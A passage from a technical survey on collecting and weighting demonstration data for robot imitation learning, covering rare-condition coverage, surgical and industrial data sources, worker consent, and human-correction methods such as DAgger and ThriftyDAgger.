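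Counting each factor separately can hide a missing combination of factors. Agia describes a robot that learned to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically. The demonstrations were split equally between the two, but most of the horizontal pulls had a white background. The policy succeeded in only 44% of tests with a white background. It often failed because it pulled horizontally when another book was lying on top, and that book fell.

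Conditions that nobody has thought of don't appear in any count. The Good–Turing estimate addresses these, and *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) traces it to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma codes. It puts the chance that the next run is of a type never seen before at

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of runs).

If 12 types appeared once each in 1,000 runs, the chance that the next run is of a type not yet seen is about 1.2%. This is because, if one of the 1,000 runs is picked at random, the chance that none of the other 999 is of the same type is exactly 12 in 1,000.

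A surgical team would find 1.2% worrying. If the types were arrangements of the ducts, and the policy injured one in five patients whose arrangement was new to it, those injuries alone would give it an overall injury rate of 0.24%, about the rate for ordinary keyhole surgery.

The runs must be a random sample of real use, so demonstrations that staff arranged do not qualify. Sorting runs into broader types tends to lower the estimate without making the robot any safer. To account for uncertainty in the estimate, a bound in *The Voice of Optimization* adds a margin of (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n), where n is the number of runs and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 29 percentage points, so the team could guarantee only that the chance is below about 30%. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 850,000 runs. The bound has to hold for any distribution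 of types, so the actual error is usually much smaller.

### Dividing the data by cost

None of these measures includes the consequences of a gap. Pal and colleagues also propose a weighted version, which multiplies the probability of each under-covered condition by the seriousness of a failure there. A team can use similar weights to decide how to divide a fixed number of demonstrations.

Suppose the domain splits into regions. Region i comes up in a fraction pᵢ of runs, a failure there costs Cᵢ, and the failure rate falls in proportion to nᵢ^(−β) as the number of demonstrations nᵢ grows. The team wants to minimize the expected cost per run, which is proportional to

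Σ pᵢ Cᵢ nᵢ^(−β),

while keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed. At the best split, moving a demonstration from one region to another brings no gain, so one more demonstration must save the same amount everywhere. That saving is β pᵢ Cᵢ nᵢ^(−β−1). Setting it equal to a constant and solving for nᵢ gives

nᵢ ∝ (pᵢ Cᵢ)^(1/(1+β)).

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, prove the same rule for groups within a dataset, but with a constant for how hard each group is to learn in place of the failure cost. The table shows the rule's results with β = 1/2 for a condition that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

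| Cost of a failure in the rare condition, relative to an ordinary failure | Share of the demonstrations it should get |
|---|---|
| Same | 1% |
| 100 times | 18% |
| 1,000 times | 50% |
| 10,000 times | 82% |

Even when failures are equally harmful in both conditions, the best allocation gives the rare condition ten times its natural share of demonstrations, because the first few demonstrations of any condition help the most. If failure in the rare condition is 1,000 times as harmful, recording 10,000 demonstrations in proportion to how often each condition occurs would yield only ten of the rare one. Splitting them evenly would lower the expected harm by more than 90%.

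The value of β is uncertain, but it has little effect on the split. For the simulated peg, Xu and colleagues fitted values from 0.19 at a clearance of 4 mm to 0.72 at 10 mm. Over that range, the 82% in the table would vary only from 87% to 79%. The total amount of data needed depends much more on β. Halving the failure rate takes 2.6 times as many demonstrations if β is 0.72, four times as many if it is 0.5, and 38 times as many if it is 0.19. For very precise tasks, then, better equipment may be a better investment than more data. Removing the robot's wrist camera worsened the clearance limit from 2.35 to 3.85 mm.

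The rule also assumes that demonstrations in one region do not improve the policy in others. Rolf and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a term that depends only on the total number of examples. If β is the same in every region, this shared learning lowers the failure rates but does not change the best split, because the total is fixed. If failure rates depend only on the total, all splits are equally good.

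Transfer between particular regions changes the split. If each ordinary demonstration taught the policy half as much about the rare condition as a dedicated one would, and dedicated demonstrations taught it nothing about ordinary conditions, the rare condition's share would fall from 50% to about 12%. Developers cannot assume that such transfer will occur. In a set of skin-lesion images, Rolf and colleagues found signs that images of patients aged 55 and over helped a model with younger patients, but not the reverse. Similarly, ordinary gallbladder operations could teach a policy how to place a clip, but not which duct to clip when the anatomy is unusual.

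A small trial dataset may not be enough to determine the split either. Rolf and colleagues used 5,000 book reviews to plan a set of 40,000 that would minimize error for the worst-served group. Across ten random draws of the 5,000, the recommended share for one of the two groups ranged from 0.002% to 82%. In surgery, the costs and probabilities would be rough guesses too. The rule therefore supports the general conclusion that rare, costly conditions need far more than their natural share better than it supports any exact percentage. It does not address how to produce the recordings safely.

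### Varied scenes or repeated demonstrations

Within a region, a team can record many demonstrations in a few settings or spread them across many settings, with only a few in each. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* reports the largest test of this choice, with over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 runs on real robots. People used handheld grippers to record tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, and the robot then attempted these tasks with new objects in new places.

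Varying the places and objects mattered much more than repeating demonstrations with the same ones. Performance stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per pairing of a place and an object, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairings. With 32 pairings, policies for four tasks succeeded in 85–92.5% of runs. For two of those tasks, four people collected all the data in one afternoon.

The researchers predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairings to score 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.93 at 32 pairings. Using 37 times as many pairings would therefore reduce the shortfall from a perfect score to about one-seventh of its size, roughly what β = 1/2 would give. They did not test the prediction. The score includes partial credit, so it isn't a success rate.

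Later work mostly agrees. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies to fetch drinks and throw away rubbish, and found that more varied objects helped regardless of the number of demonstrations, though with diminishing returns. *Physical AI* calls the value of diversity the most consistent finding in the field, but warns that few studies are controlled and that the fitted curves are uncertain because each result is based on only tens or hundreds of trials. It also cites a 2026 result in which a pretrained model needed only a third to a fifth as much task data as a model trained on the task alone.

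In the simulated peg task, the failure rate did keep falling as demonstrations accumulated, but each demonstration had new random positions and sizes, so the extra ones added variety within a narrow domain. The style of the demonstrations also mattered. The clearance limit improved from 2.35 to 1.27 mm when Xu and colleagues replaced a cautious demonstrator, which realigned the peg at the hole, with one that pushed it straight in. The direct approach worked only about half the time at 5 mm, and they kept only its successes. They think realigning made the task harder for the policy to learn because similar images led to different actions. Copying this change could be risky for a high-stakes robot, since it removes examples of correcting a misalignment.

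Zha and colleagues offer a way to choose which factors to vary. They train several policies with different amounts of the existing demonstrations for a factor or pair of factors, and fit a curve to the success rates. They then collect all the new demonstrations for the factor or pair with the largest predicted gain. In simulation, 100 extra demonstrations chosen this way brought average success to 66.9%, compared with 55.4% for splitting them equally and 58.5% for putting them all into the factor with the lowest success rate. The weakest factor isn't always the one that more data would improve most. *Scale Up Strategically* (2026) uses a simpler method. It reports that policies rely on color and object type more than on position, size or the verb in the instruction, and it directs extra data to the neglected factors.

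These methods aim to raise average success. Zha and colleagues ran only about 15 trials per policy on real robots, which would almost never reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs. A team could fit the same curves to expected cost, but that would require far more trials, probably in simulation.

### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

A team that already has a dataset and a policy can ask which demonstrations caused its failures. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate this with influence functions, which predict how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it. The method works as follows:

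1. Run the policy and score each run +1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. For every action in those runs, estimate how giving a demonstration more weight would change the probability of that action.
3. Multiply each estimate by the score of its run, add them up within each run and average over the runs. A demonstration ranks high if it makes the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely.
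4. Remove the lowest-ranked demonstrations, or add the highest-ranked ones from a new batch.

The estimate in step 2 is −∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a). Here (s, a) is a moment in the demonstration, (s′, a′) is a moment in the test run, ℓ is the training loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. −H⁻¹∇ℓ(s, a) is how the model's parameters would shift, and ∇log π(a′|s′) converts that shift into a change in the probability of a′.

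Agia's thesis reports tests on three real tasks, using 25 runs to rank the demonstrations and 25 to measure the result. In one task, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. The bin was slid into place in two-thirds of the demonstrations and lifted in the rest. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Training on demonstrations chosen with CUPID raised the success rate to 84–88%. Success rose from 44% to 84% on a bookshelf task and improved by 38% on a rope-tying task.

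In simulation, the value of pruning depended on the task. On one two-armed task, a version of CUPID that also scored each demonstration's consistency produced a policy that beat a published one while using less than a third of the 300 demonstrations. On another task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Apparent quality was also an unreliable guide to which demonstrations to keep. The same consistency score hurt performance on the bin task because lifting varied more than sliding and so scored as lower quality. The selected data also improved a pretrained VLA, which suggests that broad pretraining doesn't teach a model to ignore bad demonstrations.

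CUPID is harder to use where failures are harmful, because it learns from failures. A surgical team would have to let the policy fail in simulation or on tissue outside a patient. The method also scores every failure as −1, so a policy that halts safely gets the same score as one that cuts the wrong duct. A team could replace −1 with a penalty based on the harm each failure causes, but if the policy cut the wrong duct once in 1,000 runs, there would be about a 97% chance that the error wouldn't appear in 25 runs.

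CUPID can only rank existing demonstrations. In the bin task, the data contained the lifting strategy, and the policy only needed to be trained on more of it. If no demonstration shows how to recover from a bad grip or a misplaced clip, ranking cannot supply one. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists failure and recovery recordings among the kinds of robot data that remain scarce.

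## Collecting demonstrations where practice can injure someone

Robots need far more demonstrations of rare, dangerous conditions than would occur naturally, but recording those demonstrations on the real job could injure someone. Developers therefore collect much of their data from safer sources. For surgery, these range from computer simulations, which cannot hurt anyone, to recordings of operations that surgeons were going to perform anyway.

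### Substitutes for practicing on patients

*Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines all of these substitutes in the largest open collection of medical robot recordings. The collection, Open-H for short, pairs video with instrument movements and contains 780 hours in 119 datasets, from 20 types of robot and more than 50 institutions. The table divides the hours by substitute, starting with the safest.

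| Substitute | What it captures | What it misses | Main costs | Hours in Open-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Exact positions of every object, with unlimited repeats | How real tissue stretches, tears and reflects light | Building the models | 84 |
| Phantom (an artificial body part) | Exact movements of a real robot | The look and feel of tissue | Robot and operator time | 119 |
| Ex vivo tissue | Real texture and resistance | Bleeding, breathing and pulse | Fresh specimens, which can be cut only once | 75 |
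| Live animals | Bleeding and movement | Human anatomy and disease | Anesthesia, ethical approval and harm to the animal | 3 |
| Operations on patients | Human anatomy and expert technique | Deliberate mistakes, and the reasons for each choice | Permission, privacy and access to the robot's data | 499 |

The row for live animals shows the hours that Open-H labels in vivo, which it counts separately from operations on patients. This is by far the smallest category, at 3 hours, although live animals are the closest substitute for patients that still lets a developer choose what to record.

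Recordings of patients make up most of the total, but 489 of the 499 hours come from one manufacturer's robot, the CMR Surgical Versius. Recording an operation adds no surgical risk for the patient, but the developer gets only the cases that happen to occur. The surgeon's next move is also often unclear from the video. Nelson and colleagues note that it can depend on what happened earlier, the patient's history and the surgeon's preferences.

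Labels can supply some of that context. The researchers labeled 500 minutes of gallbladder removals by hand, then trained a model to label all 80 hours of the Versius gallbladder recordings. The model correctly identified the phase of surgery about 65% of the time and the surgeon's gesture 56% of the time on operations it had not seen. A policy trained on the model's labels would therefore learn from many incorrect ones.

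### Why earlier surgical datasets were small

For over a decade, the main public dataset for surgical manipulation was JIGSAWS, which has about 3 hours of recordings from 103 short trials of suturing, knot-tying and needle-passing on a bench. Its successors were larger but still narrow. SutureBot has about 6 hours of suturing, and ImitateCholec has about 20 hours of clipping and cutting during gallbladder removal. *MiDAS* (Weerasinghe, Roodabeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that two research assistants with no clinical role recorded all of ImitateCholec on a single robot, using pig tissue.

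Nelson and colleagues attribute the difficulty of collecting surgical data to safety protocols, ethics reviews and privacy rules, along with the robots themselves. Manufacturers build surgical robots for hospitals and often keep the movement data proprietary, so most research groups had to develop their own hardware and software to record it. These separate recording systems also made the datasets hard to combine. For example, surgical robots have a clutch that lets the surgeon reposition the hand controls while the instruments stay still. A model trained without data on when the clutch was pressed would learn from instrument movements that never happened.

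Weerasinghe and colleagues found a way to record surgeons without the manufacturer's data. They attached position sensors to the finger grips of a da Vinci surgical robot's console, mounted a depth camera above it and put force sensors on the pedals. They recorded 212 minutes of suturing on models containing pig tissue at a training course for surgeons. Eighty percent of the trainees disagreed that the sensors had hurt their performance. The method still estimates the instruments' movements from the surgeon's hands.

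### What surgical data adds to general robot data

Nelson and colleagues used Open-H to test whether a policy learns something from surgical recordings that it does not learn from general robot data. They further trained GR00T-N1.6, a general-purpose VLA from NVIDIA, on 601 hours of real surgical recordings and called the result GR00T-H. The Versius operations made up about 80% of those hours, but they limited them to 20% of the training steps so that one robot would not dominate.

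The study compared GR00T-H with the original GR00T-N1.6 and ACT, a smaller policy with no earlier robot training. All three trained on the same suturing demonstrations. In the main test, a robot had to pick up a needle, pass it between its instruments, push it through a silicone pad, pull it out and tie a knot. The other tests scored stages of the task separately and averaged the results.

| Policy | Whole task completed | Average stage, 2 hours of demonstrations | Average stage, 6 hours | Average stage, new wound and lighting |
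|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-H | 25% | 47% | 73% | 54% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 0% | 20% | 37% | 30% |
| ACT | 0% | 47% | 50% | 5% |

A fourth model, LingBot-VA, predicts future video as well as actions. It had trained on 50 hours of Open-H but also completed none of its attempts. The 25% is 5 successes in 20 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 49%. GR00T-H pulled ahead when pushing the needle through the pad. It got past that step in 12 of 20 attempts, compared with 4 each for GR00T-N1.6 and ACT.

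The most useful comparison is between GR00T-H and GR00T-N1.6, which differ mainly in their surgical training. Training on general robot data alone gave worse results than no earlier training when the setup was familiar, but better results when the wound and lighting changed. General data seems to help a policy cope with a new scene, while surgical data seems to improve its handling of the needle. Some of GR00T-H's advantage could come from Open-H including recordings from the type of robot used in the test. But GR00T-H also beat GR00T-N1.6 on two other surgical robots, and on one of them both had only 22 minutes of demonstrations. The comparison cannot separate the effect of patient recordings from that of recordings on phantoms and ex vivo tissue.

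The researchers also tested GR00T-H on pork belly, dividing a complete suture into 29 steps. They tried each step 10 times, and the average success rate was 64%. All three knot-tying steps succeeded every time, but the two steps that cut the thread succeeded only 2 and 3 times out of 10.

The team tested each step separately, so the 64% is an average success rate per step, not the chance of finishing a suture. If steps failed independently and the robot could not retry, it would complete all 29 at most 0.64²⁹ of the time, or about twice in a million attempts. Pork belly also doesn't bleed or move, and GR00T-H cannot detect torn tissue. Nelson and colleagues consider the results well below what reliable autonomous surgery would need.

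### Estimating movements from surgical video

Surgical video is much more plentiful than recordings that include the robot's movements. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) estimates the missing movements from the video. A network first outlines the instrument in each frame. A program then draws a 3D model of the instrument and adjusts its position and angle until the drawing matches the frame, with a penalty for jerky motion. After correcting for a consistent error in depth, the program uses the change from one frame to the next as the action label.

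When the researchers checked these rough labels against recorded movements, the average error was 6.3 mm and 4.1° for a needle holder, and 9.5 mm and 7.0° for curved scissors. A robot that replayed positions with an error of 9.5 mm could easily cut the wrong duct. The policy instead trains on movements between frames, so a constant offset cancels out. It also trains on an equal number of phantom examples with exact labels, and errors on the video examples count half as much.

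In one test, the robot had to cut a clipped duct or artery next to a gallbladder without damaging other tissue. The researchers trained each model on 700 phantom demonstrations, with or without 700 video clips, and ran 20 trials in each condition. π0 is a general-purpose vision-language-action (VLA) model. In the "unusual" tissue, the duct and artery were swapped or not fully exposed.

| Model | Phantom: without → with video | Normal ex vivo tissue | Unusual ex vivo tissue |
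|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 80% → 85% | 15% → 70% | 15% → 50% |
| π0 | 50% → 65% | 0% → 35% | 10% → 20% |
| GR00T-H | 80% → 70% | 20% → 55% | 25% → 50% |

Success on a phantom was a poor guide to success on tissue. Without video, ACT cut correctly in 80% of phantom trials but in 15% of trials on normal tissue.

A second task, picking up a needle, helps to explain the improvement. Policies trained on 500 phantom demonstrations had a success rate of 14%, averaged over the three models and two tissue backgrounds. Doubling the demonstrations to 1,000 lowered the rate to 8%, probably because the policies became more specialized to the phantom. Adding 500 video clips instead raised it to 31%. With the clips' estimated movement labels set to zero, the rate was 17%, so most of the benefit came from those labels.

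The cutting result is weaker evidence for using video of real operations. Its clips came from ImitateCholec, so they showed pig tissue in a laboratory, much like the tissue in the test. The needle clips included human prostate surgery, but picking up a needle requires no judgment about anatomy. Even with video, the best models failed on half of the unusual anatomy, where a surgeon would most want the policy to be reliable. Chen and colleagues counted both timeouts and trials they stopped to prevent damage as failures, so the success rates don't show how often the robot would have injured a patient.

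### Remote operation and hand-held grippers in industry

An industrial robot can practice on real parts in an empty cell, where a mistake damages a part rather than injuring someone. In industry, substitutes for practice on the real task therefore mostly save time, except when the task puts a worker within reach of the arm.

Teleoperation, or controlling the robot remotely, produces demonstrations that match the robot most closely, because the robot itself makes every recorded movement. But it ties up both a robot and a person, and it is clumsy because operators often cannot feel what the gripper is touching, as Potter notes.

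A cheaper method is to give a person a hand-held gripper fitted with cameras and a position tracker. Unlike ordinary video, this records the gripper's position and how far it is open, as Ye and colleagues explain. But it doesn't record how hard the person was trying to push. Surendran, Peri and Watkins (2026), in *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts*, show why this matters for assembly. A typical robot controller produces a force

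F ∝ K(x_d − x),

where x_d is the position the controller is aiming for, x is the gripper's actual position and K is the stiffness. To press a part into place, the controller has to aim for a point beyond the surface. A hand-held gripper records only x, so a robot that copies it may push too weakly. Raising the stiffness makes the robot follow the recorded path more closely, but it can also cause large contact forces, which would be a hazard with a worker's hand nearby.

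The researchers compared the methods on a task in which a robot inserts a pipe into a tight opening. Each result comes from 30 trials.

| Demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 hand-held | 13% |
| 328 hand-held | 27% |
| 100 hand-held and 81 short remote segments | 50% |
| 100 hand-held and 200 short remote segments | 73% |
| 60 complete remote | 63% |
| 120 complete remote | 93% |

More hand-held data barely helped. Operators used remote operation to record short segments of only the part of the task where the first policy kept failing, about 3% of the gripper's path. Each segment took 6.7 seconds on average, compared with 15.3 for a complete remote demonstration. The policy needed a separate component for each kind of data and a switch between them. Mixing the two kinds of data without these gave a success rate of 7%.

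Remote data can be specific to one machine. When Surendran and colleagues moved the 93% policy to a second robot of the same model, it succeeded in 1 of 10 trials. A factory that trains on one robot and installs copies elsewhere would need to test each one.

*HiFi-UMI* (2026) reports a much better result for hand-held data. Across two VLAs and four tabletop tasks, policies trained on hand-held data succeeded in 206 of 320 trials, compared with 205 for those trained on remote operation. The tasks, such as wiping a stain and putting a remote control in a box, probably depended less on exact force than the pipe task did, and the hand-held device had the same gripper and wrist cameras as the robot. The hand-held policies also had 3,200 demonstrations per task, compared with about 300 for remote operation. The comparison is still fair in terms of collection effort, because each usable remote demonstration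 took several times longer and needed a second person to reset the scene and watch for danger.

Matching the demonstration camera's angle to the robot's appears to matter. In *ModPack* (2026), a hand-held device recorded the task from a different angle than the robot's camera. The policy trained on this data had half the success rate of one trained on demonstrations collected on the robot, despite using more than twice as many demonstrations, gathered in a similar total time.

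### Cameras worn by workers

Filming people at their jobs requires no robot. The video covers far more tasks than remote operation can, but it contains no robot actions. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses it to teach a model how scenes change, then uses remote demonstrations to teach the actions. The team, from Mimic Robotics and BMW, recorded 296 hours of 31 car-manufacturing tasks. Worn cameras supplied 77 of those hours, including footage of 11 tasks that nobody had performed by remote operation.

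One task was to pick soft foam parts from a bin and place them in slots. The model succeeded in 77.5% of trials with two hours of remote demonstrations and 95% with eight hours, while π0.5, a general-purpose VLA, reached 82.5% with 32 hours. The gap overstates the saving in data collection, because the video part of the model had already been trained on footage from the whole industrial dataset, including this task. On a second type of robot, with two-finger grippers, the two models tied at 60% across two other tasks.

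That experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the worn cameras, because the model had also trained on a vast amount of general video. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) held the robot data fixed and increased only the human video, from about 18 hours to 1,848. Errors in predicted wrist position fell by 10–20%, but errors in finger movement did not fall consistently. Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose modestly, from 38% to 44% for a VLA and from 40% to 45% for a model that also predicts video.

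*HumanEgo* (2026) reports 92.5% success on four real tasks after training on human video alone, but its precision levels off at about 1 cm. That might be enough to put an item in a shipping box, but fitting a part or clipping a duct needs much more accuracy. For those jobs, video from worn cameras could only supplement robot data.

### Copies of the workcell

A team can also build a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings and let the policy practice there, but the policy usually performs better in simulation than on the real robot. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) found that success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation. One model put an object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but only 3 of 9 real ones, mainly because the real bin was lighter and easier to knock away.

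Policies trained in simulation transfer less reliably to real robots when parts fit tightly. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), one such policy inserted a real part in 10 of 10 attempts with 10 mm of clearance, 9 of 10 with 2 mm and 6 of 10 with 0.5 mm. *SPARR* (2026) puts the best earlier success rates for simulation-trained assembly at about 80%, whereas industry typically requires 95% or more. It raised success to 95–100% by having the real robot learn a correction to the simulation-trained policy. *TwinBridge* (2026) averaged 98% on five laboratory tasks in a similar way, with people stepping in during the real robot's practice.

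Both methods have an unfinished policy practice on the real task, which is possible in an empty cell but not on a patient.

### Consent and privacy

Patients and workers also have a say in what developers may record, which affects coverage. In surgery, privacy rules can remove information that the policy needs. A surgeon may choose a different cut because of the patient's earlier operations, but that medical history is sensitive and difficult to share. Hospitals that share recordings may also treat different patients than other hospitals do, so even a large dataset could lack anatomy or disease seen elsewhere.

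The main difficulty for workers is that they may not be able to refuse to record their work. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who earns $90 a month packing aprons in a textile factory in India. She had been told to wear a camera three times, and learned from the reporter that the footage was for training robots to do her job.

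Some projects set clearer terms with the people they record. *RoboCap-10k* (2026) recorded employees in 11 countries during normal paid shifts. The employees signed consent forms and received extra pay, and the project bars using the footage to judge their performance. In *HubEgo-100K* (2026), skilled workers filmed themselves and agreed that their recordings could train robots, though the company collecting the data did not run the project as an institutional human-subjects study.

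Stronger protection for the people recorded can make the data less realistic. *IndEgo* (2025) warns that consent is a greater concern between employers and employees, and it recorded volunteers in controlled research settings instead of working factories. *HiFi-UMI* masks every face in its released video, which protects bystanders but also hides where they are looking. A robot could use that information to judge whether a nearby worker has noticed its arm.

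Weak protection can also distort the data, because workers who think a recording might be used against them have a reason to switch off the camera after a mistake or near miss. Those recordings are among the ones a robot working beside people needs most.

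## Collecting corrections from a human supervisor

Ordinary demonstrations lack recovery examples, but developers can collect them by running the policy while a person watches and corrects it. The mathematical case for doing this is weakest for irreversible mistakes.

### How errors grow with the length of a task

Suppose a task takes T steps, and a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step when developers test it on states from the demonstrations. In the worst case of compounding error, every action after the first wrong one is wrong too. A mistake at step t then spoils the remaining T − t steps, which adds up to about εT²/2 wrong steps per run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit for plain imitation as

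extra cost ≤ T²ε,

where each step can cost at most 1. On some tasks the cost does grow this fast, so a cleverer proof could not remove the square.

The limit is different if ε is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches by itself:

extra cost ≤ uTε.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a demonstrator can straighten a tilted box in about five steps, u is about 5. For a run of 1,000 steps with an error rate of one in 100,000, the first limit is 10 wrong steps per run and the second is 0.05.

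No expert can undo a wrongly cut duct, so u is close to T and the two limits are nearly the same. Because u is a maximum, one irreversible action anywhere in the task removes the advantage. These limits describe the worst case, so corrections may still help in surgery, but without a theoretical guarantee.

### DAgger step by step

Ross and colleagues' procedure for lowering the error rate in the states a policy reaches is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

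1. An expert demonstrates the task, and developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy runs, and a computer records every state it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. Developers add the new labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the version that performs best in validation.

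In step 2, the computer can also let the expert choose the action at random moments, less often with each round. This keeps a poor early policy out of states that a better one would never reach. However, Ross and colleagues report that giving the policy full control after the first round often works best.

DAgger's guarantee has demanding conditions. Some policy of the chosen type must exist that can imitate the expert well in all the states visited, including the awkward ones. The number of rounds must also be on the order of uT, even with unlimited runs per round, or u²T² with only a few. Ignoring constants, the box example would need 5,000 rounds in the first case and 25 million in the second, though a finer analysis might lower the second figure. Real projects use far fewer rounds, so the theory is a reason to try corrections but can't certify the resulting policy.

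Foster, Block and Misra (2024) question how much corrections add. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, they prove that the cost of plain imitation can also grow only in proportion to T. Their result applies when developers minimize the −log π objective described earlier, the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and a single model handles every step and can match the expert exactly. Under those conditions, correcting the policy as it runs gives no better guarantee unless developers assume more about the policy.

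This result doesn't apply well to robot arms. The proof assumes the policy usually chooses exactly the expert's action, which is possible for words or chess moves, but a predicted joint angle is always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that errors can then grow exponentially with T if the policy is smooth and simple, even on a system that settles by itself when disturbed. Action chunks and generative policies reduced the problem in their simulations, and it largely disappears if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states. But if the system is unstable, like a balancing humanoid, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

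Experiments mostly favor corrections. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), errors grew strongly with task length for plain imitation and more weakly for DAgger, probably because policies trained with DAgger could recover. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) studied policies that output actions in chunks, found few states in which an error clearly died away, and concluded that developers who want a policy to recover should explicitly train it to do so.

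### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger is hard to use safely on a real machine. In the simplest version, a partly trained policy controls the machine the whole time, and the expert's corrections have no effect until the next round of training. People steer worse when they can't see the machine respond to their corrections. If the computer instead switches randomly between the person and the policy, the controls seem to lag and the person may overcorrect.

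*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) addresses these problems by letting the supervisor decide who is in control. The supervisor watches the policy, takes over when it looks unsafe, brings the robot back to a safe state and then returns control. The computer adds only the supervisor's actions to the training data.

The researchers tested HG-DAgger on a car weaving between parked cars. In the tests on a real vehicle, the parked cars existed only in software, so hitting one did no damage, and a safety driver monitored every run. Over about 5,000 recorded moments, plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. The researchers caution that this is too little data for a firm conclusion.

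Takeovers also show which situations people consider dangerous. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same task and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They set a threshold at the average uncertainty in the most recent quarter of takeovers. In simulation, runs that started above this threshold had 12 times the collision rate of runs that started below it. Developers could use such a threshold to trigger an automatic alarm.

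### Letting the robot ask for help

A supervisor using HG-DAgger has to watch constantly, which becomes impractical with several robots. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot request help under either of two conditions:

- **Novelty.** Several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data, disagree about what to do.
- **Risk.** A second model, trained to predict whether the robot will reach its goal, gives it a poor chance.

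A robot that asks for help only in novel states would not ask in familiar states where a mistake could do serious harm. The moment before cutting a duct, for example, appears in every demonstration of the operation, but it is when an error matters most. To save the expert's time, some later methods still use novelty alone to decide when to ask, including *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025).

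The user of ThriftyDAgger sets a budget for help requests, such as 1% of steps. The program then sets each threshold so that only 1% of the states the robot has already visited exceed it. The conditions for returning control to the robot are stricter than those for requesting help, which keeps control from switching back and forth.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. In SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, two earlier methods, the robot requests help when it predicts that the person would act differently.

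| Method | Successes without help, out of 100 | Human actions per successful training run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 24 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 13 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 49 | 35 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 49 | 8 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 44 |

ThriftyDAgger used over twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger, so part of its lead could come from extra data. But the risk-only version also used many human actions and did no better than the novelty-only version, which suggests that the timing of requests for help matters too. Each method was also tested in 15 attempts at routing a cable around four pegs with a da Vinci surgical robot. Plain imitation never succeeded, HG-DAgger succeeded 10 times and ThriftyDAgger succeeded 12 times. Both interactive methods succeeded in all 15 attempts when a person could still step in.

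### Deciding which recordings count

A run with a takeover mixes good and bad behavior. The policy was probably doing something wrong just before the person stepped in, and a developer who trains on the whole run teaches the policy to repeat it. Sirius, which Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, developed for robots already in use, sorts recordings into four classes: demonstrations, ordinary robot actions, takeovers and the moments just before takeovers. Each example in class c gets the weight

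w = P*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the class's share of the data and P*(c) is the share of influence it should have. For instance, if takeovers make up 5% of the data and should have half the influence, each one counts ten times. The moments before takeovers count for less. Across two simulated and two real tasks, Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots.

Sirius relies on supervisors stepping in promptly. If a supervisor reacts late, some of the bad behavior may fall outside the segment that the program gives less weight, and the policy will learn from that behavior at full weight.

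Corrections also need to be combined with the original training data. In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) ran a VLA on ten simulated household tasks, used an uncertainty estimate to find where it needed help, and recorded an expert finishing the task from there. Adding these recordings to the original data raised success from 59.8% to 72.4%, while adding the same number of demonstrations from the usual starting positions raised it only to 60.2%. Training on the new recordings alone lowered success to 28.4%, because the VLA forgot tasks it could already do. The researchers could reset the simulator to any state where the VLA was uncertain, which is impossible with a patient.

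### Learning from outcomes as well as corrections

All the methods so far treat the person's action as the right answer. Reinforcement learning instead scores the outcome of each run and adjusts the policy to raise the expected score, so the policy can outperform its supervisor. The robot also has to try actions that may fail, and human takeovers cut short the worst attempts.

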